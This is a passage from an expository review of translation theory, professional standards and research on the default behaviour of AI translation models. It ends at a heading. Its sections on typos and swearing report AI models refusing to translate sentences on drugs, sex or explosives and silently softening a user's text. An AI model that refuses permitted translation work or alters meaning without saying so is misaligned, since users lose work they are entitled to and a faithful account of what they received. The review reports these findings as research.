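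Readers expect a translation to resemble its source and rely on that resemblance, and their reliance is the better argument for staying close to the source text. The argument is strongest for changes that readers couldn't detect and would care about, such as an added fact or a shift in the author's attitude. It is much weaker for changing a comma, or the "gentle" in "gentle reminder" if *petit rappel* is just as kind.

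Gutt thinks much criticism of translations comes from readers who expected something the translator wasn't attempting. He says the label "translation" has "no generally agreed content", and, like Nord, he advises translators to explain to their readers what they are trying to do. An AI translator can put the explanation next to the French, but if Sam copies only the French into an email, Alex won't see it.

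## What professional briefs, standards and codes of conduct require

Professional translators can settle many of these questions before they start by agreeing with the client on what the translation is for. Industry standards cover how to write down such agreements. Professional bodies for translators and court interpreters also have codes of conduct, which apply even if the client has explained nothing.

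### A brief for Sam's message

Sam might send a translator this (invented) brief along with the reminder:

> Email to a contractor, English into French (France). It has to get Alex's form to us in time, and Alex won't see the English.
>
> Alex and I haven't met. Keep it short and friendly, and soften the line about the badge if it would sound rude.
>
> 07/08 is 8 July. Please write the month as a word.
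>
> I need it by noon. Call me if anything is unclear. Sam

The brief is about three times as long as the message, which may be why hardly anyone would write one for a two-line email. But a translator who reads it will probably send the short *Bonjour* version, with *le 8 juillet* in place of *le 7 août*. "Alex and I haven't met" is enough for the translator to choose *votre*, even though Sam doesn't mention *vous*.

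### What the standards ask for

The industry calls the contents of a brief "specifications". Three ISO standards deal with them: ISO 17100 on translation services, ISO 11669 on planning a translation project and ISO 5060 on evaluating the result.

Translation companies can be certified against ISO 17100, *Translation services* (2015), which sets requirements for a service that meets "applicable specifications". These can come from the client, the translation company itself, industry codes, best-practice guides or legislation. So a company with a house rule that letters to strangers use *vous* already has a specification for Sam's message, even if Sam sends only the text. As Miyata and Miyauchi note, the company must also make sure that somebody analyses the source text before translation, and that person could notice that 07/08 can be read two ways. ISO marked the standard for revision in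 August 2025.

In *ISO 11669*, an article for the British trade body ATC, Crossley explains that ISO 17100 stresses the need for specifications but leaves each company to work out how to write them. The standard ISO 11669 gives guidance on this, mainly for people who order translations. ISO's *Translation projects* (2024) puts more emphasis on the client and provider's shared responsibility for the specifications than the 2012 edition did. Nord's advice that uncooperative clients must take what they get leaves most of that responsibility with the client.

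The final draft of the same standard, ISO's *Translation projects* (2023), lists the parameters that specifications can cover. The content parameters include the audience, purpose, type of text, terminology, style, register, target-language conventions and format. Others cover the process, such as technology and quality checks, or the project in general, such as risks, confidentiality, delivery and pay.

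One of the content parameters, "content correspondence", concerns how fully and closely the target text should follow the source text. The default in *Structured Specifications and Translation Parameters (version 6.0)*, an older list of 21 parameters, is to translate the whole text and adapt it to the place where people will read it, unless the client asks for something else. A client who wants the prices in a British text to stay in pounds in the German version should therefore specify this. The default suits date formats better than prices. Rewriting 07/08 as *8 juillet* keeps the same date if the translator knows which day the writer meant, but converting £50 into euros produces a figure that the seller never quoted.

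The same list includes a warning that register is often hard to infer from the source text. Its example is an informal conversation between friends, for which the client should ask the German translator to use *du*, the equivalent of *tu*.

A full set of parameters is far too long for most clients. Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, shorten it. They treat purpose, target audience and style (including register and tone) as essential for every project, while terminology, legal requirements, cultural adaptation, length, formatting and regional variants depend on the job. They drew on ISO's standards, but the ranking is their own judgement. It seems sensible for the investor-relations texts on which they later tested it. But it would have missed the most important line in Sam's brief, because knowing that the message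 is a friendly reminder to a French contractor doesn't tell a translator which day Sam meant.

### Requirements nobody has stated

Under ISO 11669, a translator may have requirements to meet even when the client hasn't stated any, because the standard defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". "Generally implied" means customary or common practice among the people involved. Specifications are only those requirements that the parties have defined and agreed upon.

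The definition of quality covers all requirements, including implied ones. But ISO 5060 defines evaluation as comparing the target text with the source text and classifying errors "with respect to translation project specifications". Suppose Sam orders a French letter without mentioning register, and the translator addresses a stranger as *tu*. The quality is poor because the translator has broken an implied requirement, but an evaluator who checks only against the agreed specifications may have no error to mark.

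Implied requirements are close to Toury's norms, and they don't help a translator find out whether Alex is a stranger either.

Neither ISO 17100 nor ISO 11669 fully covers AI translation. ISO 17100 excludes machine output, even if someone edits it afterwards. ISO 11669 has an annex on using unedited machine translation, but its final draft states that no international standard sets requirements for that use.

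### How MQM defines a good translation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for judging translations by marking errors, sorting them into categories and weighting them by severity. According to *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024), WMT, the leading annual competition for machine translation systems, has used MQM as its official method of human evaluation since 2021.

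The definition of quality behind it comes from the American linguist Alan Melby, who developed it with Arle Lommel. In Lommel's (2013) version, a quality translation is as accurate and fluent as its audience and purpose require and "complies with all other negotiated specifications, taking into account end-user needs". The idea comes from quality management in manufacturing, where a product is good if it meets its requirements.

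*Defining Translation Quality* (Koby, Fields and colleagues, 2014) describes two cases in which a translation needs little polish. An intelligence analyst translating intercepted messages may be told not to correct spelling or grammar unless the mistakes would affect a military decision, because the information loses its value within hours. In the other case, a company uses machine translation to match customers' questions to a database of answers. When the software can't find a match, a human translator rewrites the question just well enough for the software to match it. Polishing that translation would waste time because nobody will read it.

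All five authors agree that MQM still requires every translation to have some accuracy, meaning correspondence between the two texts, and some fluency, meaning grammar, spelling and cohesion in the new one. The help-desk translator can ignore grammar but must get the keywords and the relations between them right. The purpose can greatly lower the required level, but under this definition a text with no correspondence to the source would be no translation at all, rather than a bad one. Koller wanted this boundary, and Vermeer never drew it clearly.

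Purpose influences MQM less in practice than in theory. Kayano and Sugawara complain that machine translation researchers have adopted its detailed list of errors but often leave the specifications implicit. Without specifications, evaluators tend to look at surface features, such as whether each word is correct, and MQM then measures something much closer to equivalence than its definition suggests.

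### Whether some duties are fixed

*Defining Translation Quality*, by Melby, Lommel and three others, gives two definitions because the five disagreed so strongly. The broad one is essentially MQM's. Under the narrow one, a high-quality translation transfers the message completely, "including denotation, connotation, nuance, and style", and in most cases reads as if a native speaker had written it for readers in the new culture. The narrow definition doesn't count summaries and free adaptations as translations, and it requires raw machine output to be edited enough to reach a minimum level.

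Only the narrow definition gives a translator guidance when there is no brief. Its supporters hold that many requirements are absolute. They point out that clients often don't know what they need, and that asking about every detail can irritate them without improving the translation. They think that for most jobs a translator needs to know only the type of text and perhaps the audience. Vermeer assumed much the same about the article for astronomers.

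Supporters of the broad definition answer that everyone who orders a translation has requirements, and that writing specifications makes them explicit. They would rather negotiate everything with the client, perhaps starting from a set of default requirements.

The dispute becomes ethical when a client asks for less than a good translation. Some believe that a translator must meet a minimum standard even then, because clients who read only one language often don't realise how poor a rough translation can be. Others say that translators who deliver more than the client ordered must tell the client, especially if it costs extra. In practice, clients who said that style didn't matter often change their minds when they see the result, and pointing to the specifications rarely satisfies them.

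Koby and colleagues suggest a compromise that might satisfy both groups. The industry would define and publish minimum levels for general situations, and any departure would need a reason and everyone's agreement in advance. This is the most useful proposal in the debate for properties the client doesn't mention. It keeps the MQM idea that a client may order almost anything, but whoever wants less than the published minimum would have to say so. The minimum would also apply whenever a client says only "translate this".

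### What the codes of conduct add

Translators' associations mostly side with the narrow definition. The International Federation of Translators' Translator's Charter, adopted in 1963 and amended in 1994, gives translators a moral and legal obligation to render the idea and form of the original exactly. It distinguishes this fidelity from literal translation and allows translators to adapt a work to make its form and atmosphere felt in another country. The American Translators Association's code requires members to convey meaning faithfully, accurately and impartially. Neither text makes the duty depend on what the client has said about the purpose.

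Court interpreters have stricter and much more specific rules. They translate speech, or read a document aloud in another language, so ISO 17100 and ISO 11669 don't apply to them. In the United States, interpreters who follow the model code published by the National Center for State Courts in 1995 add nothing, omit nothing and explain nothing without the court's permission. They preserve the speaker's register and interpret every statement, even if it is obscene, rambling or obviously mistaken. Under the code of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, they also keep hedges, false starts and repetitions. Interpreters who haven't heard or understood something must ask rather than guess.

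These rules do not require word-for-word translation, which the model code rejects where it would distort the meaning. They protect the evidence, because judges and juries assess a witness's credibility partly by how the witness speaks. An interpreter who turns "I, well, I think maybe he had a knife" into "He had a knife" has changed the testimony.

The two sets of duties differ most in who can waive them. A client who orders a translation under a negotiated brief can ask for a simpler register, corrected errors or a summary, but a lawyer who hires an interpreter can't ask them to make a swearing witness sound polite. A brief is a written application of skopos theory, and ISO and MQM add that the client and the provider should both agree to it. The charter resembles Nida's approach in requiring both idea and form while tolerating adaptation. The court codes are closest to Gutt's direct translation,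 because an interpreter claims to convey everything the witness conveyed, including the hesitation.

Skopos theorists could reply that the court codes are only a brief that the legal system wrote once for everybody. Vermeer's courtroom translator keeps the blot in the French will because the judge needs to see it. This is a good reply, and it explains why the rules for interpreting a witness don't suit an office email. If Sam had typed "teh form" by mistake, it would be silly for a French translator to invent a matching misspelling for Alex. But the codes also protect the witness, who didn't order the interpreting and has no say in its purpose, and Nord's principle of loyalty explains this protection better than Vermeer's rules do.

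The codes help only partly with Sam's message. The rule on register doesn't settle the choice between *ton* and *votre*, which the English leaves open. The rule against guessing does apply to the date, which has two readings. A court interpreter reading the message aloud in French could ask the judge for permission to explain the ambiguity, and a translator able to phone Sam could ask which date is right.

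### How often clients supply a brief

There is little evidence on what briefs tell translators. The best figures come from Janet Fraser's study of 296 professional translators, as reported in a footnote in Viseu (2015), *O briefing de tradução e a prática tradutória*. Only 12% of the translators (roughly 36 people) received information about the audience of the target text, and 21% (roughly 62) about its function. They also said they had trouble getting glossaries and adequate briefs from clients.

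Fraser published those figures in 2000, before most clients ordered translations online. Viseu's summary doesn't make clear whether the others never received such information or usually didn't. Translators without a brief may know a regular client well enough not to need one. The figures do fit Nord's description of the typical client, who mentions only a deadline. In Viseu's account, briefs never became common among professional translators, and many people regard them as a classroom exercise.

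Viseu calls the subject little studied and found no Portuguese research devoted to it. She cites Chesterman's 2007 remark that scholars needed to know more about how a brief affects a translator's thinking and the finished text. Koby and colleagues couldn't find reliable statistics even on what kinds of translation the industry produces.

There is even less evidence about what translators do without a brief. The narrow definition of quality probably best describes what experienced translators aim for. One of its supporters, a veteran NATO translator, rejected the broad definition after hours of debate at NATO's Brussels office. But this is testimony about professional ideals, and nobody has measured how translators choose between *tu* and *vous* for a stranger's email. Clients would rarely find out how the translator made that choice. *MQM-DQF* (2018), a set of tutorial slides, describes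 one major language company where nobody ever checks 95% of the translated text.

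## What AI systems do when told only to translate

Researchers know more about the defaults of language models than about those of human translators. Models are easier to study because they can translate a thousand sentences overnight without being told what the translations are for. Few studies use a request as bare as "translate this", but several come close.

### How literal the output is

Translation scholars have long suspected that translators start with a literal version and move away from it as they revise. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, checked whether software does the same. They had six language models and two older translation-only systems translate 960 English passages into 54 languages. The prompt for the language models included the whole document and asked for one translation, without favouring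 a literal version or a free one.

Their index of literalness combines six measures, such as how closely the sequence of nouns and verbs follows the English and how many words have a direct counterpart. They tested the measures on idioms. For example, a French version of "I have other fish to fry today" that mentions fish should score as more literal than an idiomatic one.

The index runs from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal), and human translations scored 0.582. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.594 in its larger version, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 and the older NLLB, from Meta, scored between 0.61 and 0.62. These gaps look tiny. But when human revisers reworked the human translations, the score fell only to 0.576, so the larger Gemma was about two revisions away from the human drafts. (The comparison leaves out translations with many errors.)

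Readers notice this literalness. In *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), three expert translators marked unnaturally literal passages in translations from English into Chinese and from German into English. In more than 40% of the documents that OpenAI's GPT-4 translated, those passages made up over a fifth of the text. One model turned a German phrase into "gain more quality of life" instead of the more natural "improve the quality of life". Sentences that kept the structure of the original were a more common problem than odd phrases. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Gemma 4's scores suggest that newer models are less literal, although the two studies measure different things.

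AI systems told only to translate tend slightly towards Nida's formal equivalence, mostly in their first attempt. When Marmonier and colleagues asked models to keep improving their own translations, the later versions became freer, and Gemma 4's last ones were much freer than the human translations.

### Culture-bound expressions

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, compared models' default translations with Newmark's two methods. They took sentences with culture-bound expressions from classic novels, including *The Great Gatsby*, *Anna Karenina* and *Don Quixote*, in 12 language combinations. The models translated each sentence once with no instructions about method, once with instructions for semantic translation and once with instructions for communicative translation. For most models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, the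 translation without instructions was closer to the semantic one. This held when the researchers changed how much randomness the models used.

Newmark might have approved of this result for *Anna Karenina*, whose language matters a good deal. It would be more revealing if it also held for office emails, which Newmark would translate communicatively, but Yuan and colleagues tested only novels, one sentence at a time.

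They also had another model, GPT-5-nano, score how well the models handled different kinds of expression, on a scale of 1 to 7. For accuracy in context, geographical and ecological terms averaged 5.03, while the category covering abstract and figurative expressions averaged 4.39. GPT-5-nano agreed only moderately with human judges, but about as well as they agreed with one another.

A model can translate a cultural expression badly even when it can recognize or produce a better translation. When Yuan and colleagues asked models to choose the best translation of each expression from several options, some chose correctly but still translated the sentence badly. Merx and colleagues found that Gemma 3 translated the opening of a fairy tale, "Once upon a time", into flat, factual Javanese, but produced a traditional opening when given a description of the story.

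### Formal or informal address

Merx and colleagues also measured which register a model uses by default, which would decide between *ton* and *votre*. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 no instructions about register and had it translate CoCoA-MT, a collection of English conversational sentences that often force a translator to choose one. The table shows the percentage of formal translations among those with a word that marks the register, so it leaves out neutral solutions like *formulaire à rendre*.

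| Target language | Casual chat | Telephone conversations | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 68 | 52 | 95 |
| French | 66 | 60 | 95 |
| Japanese | 37 | 27 | 70 |
| German | 11 | 10 | 78 |
| Spanish | 3 | 6 | 56 |
| Italian | 1 | 4 | 29 |
| Dutch | 0 | 4 | 29 |

The model translates a call-centre conversation more formally than a chat in every language, although nobody has told it which is which. This resembles Vermeer's implicit skopos, where the translator infers the purpose from the kind of text. The differences between languages look more like Toury's norms. French speakers use *vous* more readily than Dutch speakers use the formal *u*, and a model trained on a lot of text in both languages could have learned this.

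If Sam's reminder is treated as something between a chat and a customer-service call, Gemma 3 would probably use *vous* in French and the informal *je* in Dutch. Nothing in the English explains the difference, since Alex might be a close friend in both cases.

### Gender the source leaves open

In 2014 the historian Londa Schiebinger pointed out that translation software often used masculine pronouns by default. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) recounts this and reports that later attempts to correct the bias have been only partly effective. The dedicated translation systems studied in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) often used the masculine form for a stereotypically male job even when the sentence contained "she".

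Language models have replaced many of those systems, but the masculine default remains. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translations, includes a test of two models on English texts that don't reveal a person's gender. Both chose masculine forms far more often than feminine ones. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports that all the systems it tested favoured the masculine when translating job titles from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into languages that have it. The translations reflected which jobs men and women do to a limited extent, but exaggerated the masculine default.

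Merx and colleagues tested Gemma 3 on English sentences where only the previous sentence showed whether someone was a man or a woman. Given the sentence alone, the model used the right gender in 47% of cases, averaged over eight languages. Even when the sentence itself showed the person's gender, the model was right in only 59% of cases. The true rates are probably higher, because the scoring counts some harmless differences in wording as errors.

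Sam's "I'm afraid" would therefore probably become *désolé*, which would lead Alex to think Sam is a man. In many languages the masculine is also the conventional form for someone whose gender is unknown, so a translator who follows target-language norms might also choose it. But *désolé* describes a particular person here, so the French is wrong if Sam is a woman, and the model could have used the neutral *malheureusement*.

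### Typos, slang and swearing

*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the instructions behind four collections of translated social media posts. In all four, the human translators corrected spelling and grammar but kept open swearing. The translators of one collection shortened expressive spellings like "gooooal" to the normal form, while those of the other three stretched the translated word too.

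Nishimwe and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that language models tend to correct non-standard language without being told to. This default agrees with the human translators on Sam's hypothetical "teh form", but it is less welcome when it removes the capitals from a "NOPE" that someone capitalized for emphasis.

Nishimwe and colleagues list censoring as something a machine might do, though no human instructions asked for it. In one of their examples, a joke about not having killed oneself after a boring match becomes a remark about not having *harmed* oneself. Their examples show that such softening is possible, but not how often it happens.

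AI systems sometimes refuse to translate a text. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of its translations in one test, and Google's PaLM 2 for 0.12%. All of these sentences touched on subjects such as drugs, sex or explosives. The refusals also depended on the target language. A sentence about an apartment exploding when an official arrived triggered a filter when translated into Czech but not into Polish. Both models are now old, but according to *Translate, then Detect* (2025), Meta's safety-trained Llama 3 also declined to translate some toxic text.

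The risk that translation software adds offensive language seems small. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) ran harmless sentences through four systems in 207 languages and found that the translations generally stayed harmless. Because the sentences contained nothing offensive, the test couldn't show whether the systems soften offensive language.

No equivalence theorist would defend softening a text without saying so, since Nida wanted the author's sarcasm and irony to come through. A skopos theorist could say that the translation serves a purpose. In Nord's example, the translator was at least thinking of Fullat's reputation, but here the purpose belongs to the company that trained the model, and the user may know nothing about it.

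### Additions, omissions and failures to translate

Small models sometimes fail to translate at all. When Merx and colleagues gave the smallest Gemma 3 no instructions about purpose, between 2.4% and 7.5% of its outputs, depending on the language, were in the wrong language or weren't translations. Sometimes it answered a question in the text instead of translating it. The larger versions produced such failures in fewer than 0.6% of outputs.

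Models also surround translations with comments. Nishimwe and colleagues had to write a program to extract the translated sentence from wordy responses. A note about the date would be useful to Sam, but a program like this would throw it away.

Less visible changes, such as a deleted hedge or an added explanation, have received less attention. Models do change a lot when asked to edit. In Marmonier and colleagues' study, they rewrote 87% to 99% of human translations, while human revisers changed about half. The human revisers were slightly more likely to change literal translations than free ones, and the reverse was true of the models.

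### Where the defaults come from

Developers usually train a language model in stages. It first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. They then train it on examples of tasks, which can include sentences paired with a human translation. Finally, they adjust it by rewarding some outputs over others, often according to what people prefer.

The paired sentences used in training rarely come with a brief. Suppose that translators have turned the same English "your" into *votre* 70 times out of 100, for formal clients, and into *ton* 30 times, for informal ones. The model learns the proportions but not the reasons. If it then always picks the most likely word, it will write *votre* every time. This may be how a moderate imbalance in the training texts becomes an almost fixed default. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* attributes the exaggerated use of masculine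 forms partly to their frequency in the training data and partly to their status as the standard form in languages such as Spanish and French.

A similar mechanism could make output literal. Translators who stay close to the wording tend to write the same thing, while those who depart from it do so in different ways, so the literal version can be the most probable single translation even if most translators avoided it. Marmonier and colleagues found some evidence for this in NLLB. When the system searched for the most probable translation, it scored 0.61 to 0.62 for literalness. When it chose words at random in proportion to their probability, it scored 0.58 to 0.59, about the same as the human translators, but its translations were much worse.

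The training translations are often too literal. Li and colleagues had experts check 500 pairs from a widely used set, and they found that unnaturally literal passages made up more than a fifth of the text in 40% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34% of the German–English ones. The researchers then had GPT-4 polish the training translations and trained a small Llama model on the result. When the experts ranked three versions of the model, with 1 as the best, the version trained on polished translations averaged 1.4 for Chinese, compared with 2.3 for the version trained on the original pairs.

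Changing the paired translations changed the output, which is good evidence that they cause some of the literalness, but they may not cause all of it. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* examined text that models had written without translating anything.

The classifier in this 2026 study labelled 60% of the German texts by Google's Gemini as translations, but a native speaker who read a small sample thought none of them were. Traces of other languages therefore seem to enter a model's writing in some other way too, even if readers seldom notice them.

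Merx and colleagues attribute the formal default to the first stage of training, where most of the text is written prose. They compared seven languages and found that the model's translations of social media posts and speech suited their purpose less well in languages where its default was more formal. They found no such link for news, where formal language is normal. The explanation is plausible, but seven languages is a small sample, and languages with elaborate politeness systems, such as Hindi and Japanese, also give a translator more chances to make mistakes. The prevalence of written prose wouldn't by itself explain why the same model was informal in almost every Spanish or Italian chat.

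The last stage of training has a clearer effect on refusals than on style. *Translate, then Detect* reports that additional training on translation reduced Llama 3's refusals in every language tested. Marmonier and colleagues found that the literalness of the model OLMo fell only from 0.610 to 0.603 after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences.

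Models that reason before answering could in principle make up for the missing brief by working out who the readers are. Merx and colleagues found that, in its written reasoning, Gemma 4 tended to draft a translation immediately and then deliberate over individual words. Nord recommends starting with the purpose and the readers instead, and leaving the choice of words until late.

### Whether the defaults amount to a position

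The models in these studies tend to stay close to the wording but correct the spelling, which mixes Newmark's semantic and communicative methods. Their choice of register depends on the kind of conversation, in line with skopos theory, but their choice of gender depends almost entirely on grammar and habit.

Some of these defaults are regular enough to predict. A model will probably use *vous* in French and treat a person of unknown gender as a man. But no single principle produces the defaults, so knowing how a model handles idioms doesn't help predict how it will translate an insult.

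Toury's idea of norms describes the pattern best. A model trained on translations learns the habits of the people who wrote them, including habits from different countries and kinds of work that no single translator would combine. It also follows some of these habits more strictly than the translators did, because it chooses the majority's solution nearly every time. Its defaults are no more binding than the habits it learned.

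### What remains unmeasured on current models

The best data on literalness and register come from open models, mainly versions of Gemma. The commercial models in Yuan and colleagues' study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are no longer the strongest their makers offer. *M-GATE* (2026) covers much newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it tests grammar and translation accuracy, so a model could do well on it and still address strangers with the informal *tu*.

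Researchers who use current models for their own work often specify the style, which hides the default. For *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 50,000 social media posts into Polish, with instructions to keep the slang, vulgarity and sarcasm. The prompt even specified which Polish swear word to use for "wtf". The translations therefore don't show what Claude would have done with the same posts without those instructions.

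None of these studies measures how often a current model softens an insult or drops a hedge when the user says only "translate this", and none covers layout or ambiguous dates. A model given Sam's message might copy 07/08, write *7 août* or *8 juillet*, or add a note. Testing it on a few hundred short messages with similar dates would be enough to find out which it does most often.

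## Whether stating the purpose improves AI translation

A user can override a model's defaults by saying what the translation is for, and researchers have started to measure how much this helps. Their experiments also bear on the debate between equivalence and skopos theory, because measuring improvement requires a definition of a better translation. A judge can assess how closely a translation matches its source text or how well it serves its purpose, and these two standards sometimes favour different translations.

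### The same sentences, with and without an instruction

Earlier studies mostly tested a few passages in one pair of languages. Merx and colleagues used 504 English items from BOUQuET, a collection of conversations, social media posts, how-to articles, stories and other texts. It includes notes on the situation behind each text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned the notes into short instructions, and a person revised them. For the sarcastic chat between two friends, the instruction specified "a casual, sarcastic message between female friends".

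Models translated each item into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, once with the instruction and once without. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every translation out of 100 on two measures. The translation rating measures how much of the source text's meaning the translation keeps. Adaptedness measures how well the translation fits the tone and situation described in the instruction. The table shows averages over the five languages.

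| Model | Rating without instruction | Change with it | Adaptedness without instruction | Change with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 68.9 | −4.7 | 63.9 | +1.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 80.5 | +2.4 | 74.2 | +11.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 88.1 | +2.0 | 82.6 | +9.1 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 94.1 | +3.6 | 87.2 | +10.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6 | +3.7 | 85.3 | +10.4 |

Most of the experiment relies on the Gemma models, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is therefore reassuring. It gained about as much from the instructions as Gemma 4 did, so a stronger model doesn't seem to make them unnecessary. (GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model either.)

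Instructions made the smallest model worse. For Javanese, its failures to translate rose from 7.0% of outputs to 45.5%, often because it wrote Indonesian instead. When it did write Javanese, the instructions improved adaptedness by 14.7 points, so it seems to have followed them but often failed to use the right language. Merx and colleagues then trained it on translations by the 27-billion-parameter model, and the failures fell to 4.0%.

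The gains depended heavily on the kind of text. Instructions raised adaptedness by 16.5 points for conversations and 14.8 for social media comments, but by only 2.5 for how-to texts. In a second collection, WMT24++, the 27-billion-parameter model gained 21.0 points on French social media posts and lost 1.1 on French news. For news, the default already suits the readers, so someone who pastes in an article and types "translate this" loses very little. Sam's reminder, however, is much closer to the conversations.

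Merx and colleagues also split the instructions into a description of the situation ("this is a conversation between two female friends") and a directive ("use casual, colloquial language"). In French, either part alone produced about two-thirds of the full gain. In Javanese, the description alone produced 42% of it and the directive alone 79%, perhaps because the model has less information about how Javanese friends write to each other. Sample translations helped much less than instructions. Five examples resembling the text raised the 12-billion-parameter model's adaptedness by 2.9 points.

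### Marked against an instruction the model never saw

The judge always saw the instruction, even when scoring a translation made without it. The uninstructed French version of "I am glad that you agree" therefore lost points for not sounding sarcastic, although nothing in the English sentence shows sarcasm. Part of the gain in adaptedness reflects how much the instruction revealed.

This is a fair way to find out what users lose by not stating a purpose, since most of them have one in mind. It is weaker evidence that a brief produces a better translation of the source text, which is what an equivalence theorist would want to know.

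The translation rating also depends on whether the judge sees the instructions. In a further test, Merx and colleagues hid them and asked the judge only how well each translation preserved the meaning. A gain of 2.4 points in French became a loss of 2.3, and a gain of 1.2 in Khmer became a loss of 3.4. They point out that a judge who sees one sentence without context may mistake a justified change for an error, and that no human has checked these scores. They still treat the result as a limit on what they can claim about meaning. When they hid the source text instead, the gain in adaptedness remained.

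The French example from Merx and colleagues shows how a judge who knows the purpose could miss a real change in meaning. In the instructed version, *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*, the last word ("in the end") implies that the friend disagreed at first, an idea found in neither the English sentence nor the instruction. A sarcastic speaker might well have meant that, or might have been annoyed about something else. Merx and colleagues praise the lighter tone and don't mention the addition. *Ravie que tu sois d'accord* ("delighted that you agree") would also have been informal, suited a female speaker and could have been just as sarcastic, without implying an earlier disagreement.

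Human checks support the distinction between the two scores, within limits. One native speaker of each language scored 160 translations with the instruction visible. The two scores usually rose and fell together, but they differed by more than 20 points for 12% of the translations and for 21.4% of those from conversations. The Khmer speaker gave one translation 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh." Gemini's adaptedness scores correlated strongly with the French speaker's (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but only moderately with the Ukrainian and Khmer speakers' (0.57 and 0.54).

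Tests that need no judge are more convincing. For English sentences where only the previous sentence shows whether someone is a man or a woman, Gemma 3 used the right gender 47% of the time. Adding the surrounding text raised this to 67.5%, and stating the person's gender in an instruction raised it to 72.9%. Even an equivalence theorist would count this as an improvement, because the original writer knew who the person was.

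In another test, Merx and colleagues checked whether the model could translate in a formal or informal register. It used the intended register in 95% of scorable cases when the prompt named the register, and in 93% when the prompt only described a situation. They got the second figure after replacing a scenario in which two strangers talk on a public discussion forum, which they had intended to call for formal language. In that scenario, the model used formal language in 89.8% of cases in Hindi, but in only 7.4% in German and 2.1% in Spanish.

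Merx and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned how people address strangers online in different countries. It also means that describing the situation leaves the choice of register to the model, so a user who needs *vous* is better off asking for it.

### Investor reports from 33 companies

Kayano and Sugawara tested a purpose that a paying client might state. They took the statement of corporate philosophy from the annual reports of 33 Japanese companies, one from each industry on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and compared five English versions. One was the company's own published translation and another came from Google Translate. The other three came from ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o:

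- a translation from the plain prompt "Please translate the following Japanese text into English"
- a translation from a prompt which explained that the text belonged to the company's investor materials and should appeal to international investors
- a revision of the Google version, with the same explanation but without the Japanese text

Both prompts with the explanation also told ChatGPT not to add information.

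Two professional evaluators, working from the Japanese and the specifications, marked errors without knowing where each version came from. Eighteen native English speakers, nearly all with degrees in fields such as accounting or finance, then ranked the versions by overall appeal without seeing the Japanese.

| Version | Evaluator 1 (weighted errors) | Evaluator 2 (weighted errors) | Place in the readers' average ranking |
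|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 1.82 | 2.29 | 5th |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 1.04 | 1.28 | 3rd |
| ChatGPT, purpose stated | 0.70 | 1.29 | 2nd |
| ChatGPT revising Google, purpose stated | 0.38 | 1.03 | 1st |

The companies' own translations ranked last with the evaluators and fourth with the readers. Kayano and Sugawara conclude that specifications let ChatGPT outperform official human translations.

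The evidence for the specifications themselves is thinner than that suggests. Comparing the plain prompt with the same model given the purpose isolates their effect. The first evaluator found a third fewer weighted errors with the purpose, but the second scored the two almost identically, at 1.28 and 1.29. Readers preferred the version with the purpose by a small but statistically significant margin. The best version also had a different starting point, so its lead may come partly from revision itself.

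The poor results of the official translations are also weak evidence about the effect of briefs. Of the 20 companies that replied to the researchers, 15 had used only human translators, who may well have had instructions. Kayano and Sugawara found plain mistakes in the official texts, such as "offering both a multitude of choices", and suspect that translators' skills varied.

The scoring also favoured the stated purpose. A style error counted 1.5 and an accuracy error 0.7, because the text was meant to attract investors. This is a proper use of specifications under ISO and MQM. An evaluator who followed Koller in putting facts and events first would have given accuracy errors more weight, and the ranking might have changed.

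All Nippon Airways' statement illustrates the choice readers faced. In the Japanese, excitement is the energy that moves people. The translation with the purpose stated keeps "energy", while the revised Google version has "the spark that moves people". "Spark" is livelier and may well appeal to investors, but it changes the meaning from what keeps people moving to what starts them moving. Readers without the Japanese could not have known that the image had changed. The official version kept the Japanese word, *waku waku*, and explained it, which tells investors more about how the company speaks.

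Readers also notice some faults more easily than others. According to *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025), a survey by 20 researchers from several fields, clumsy wording usually damages people's trust in a machine translation more than inaccuracy does, although inaccuracy can mislead them more. A company needs to know whether investors will like the text, and a ranking by appeal shows that, but it doesn't show whether the text matches the meaning of the Japanese. Kayano and Sugawara checked the translations for accuracy and found no serious errors of meaning, though ChatGPT misread some names. They also warn that it sometimes added information that wasn't in the source.

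Finding people who can check both sides is hard. Of the 24 evaluators recruited for the error analysis, only two finished it.

### Prompts built on translation theory

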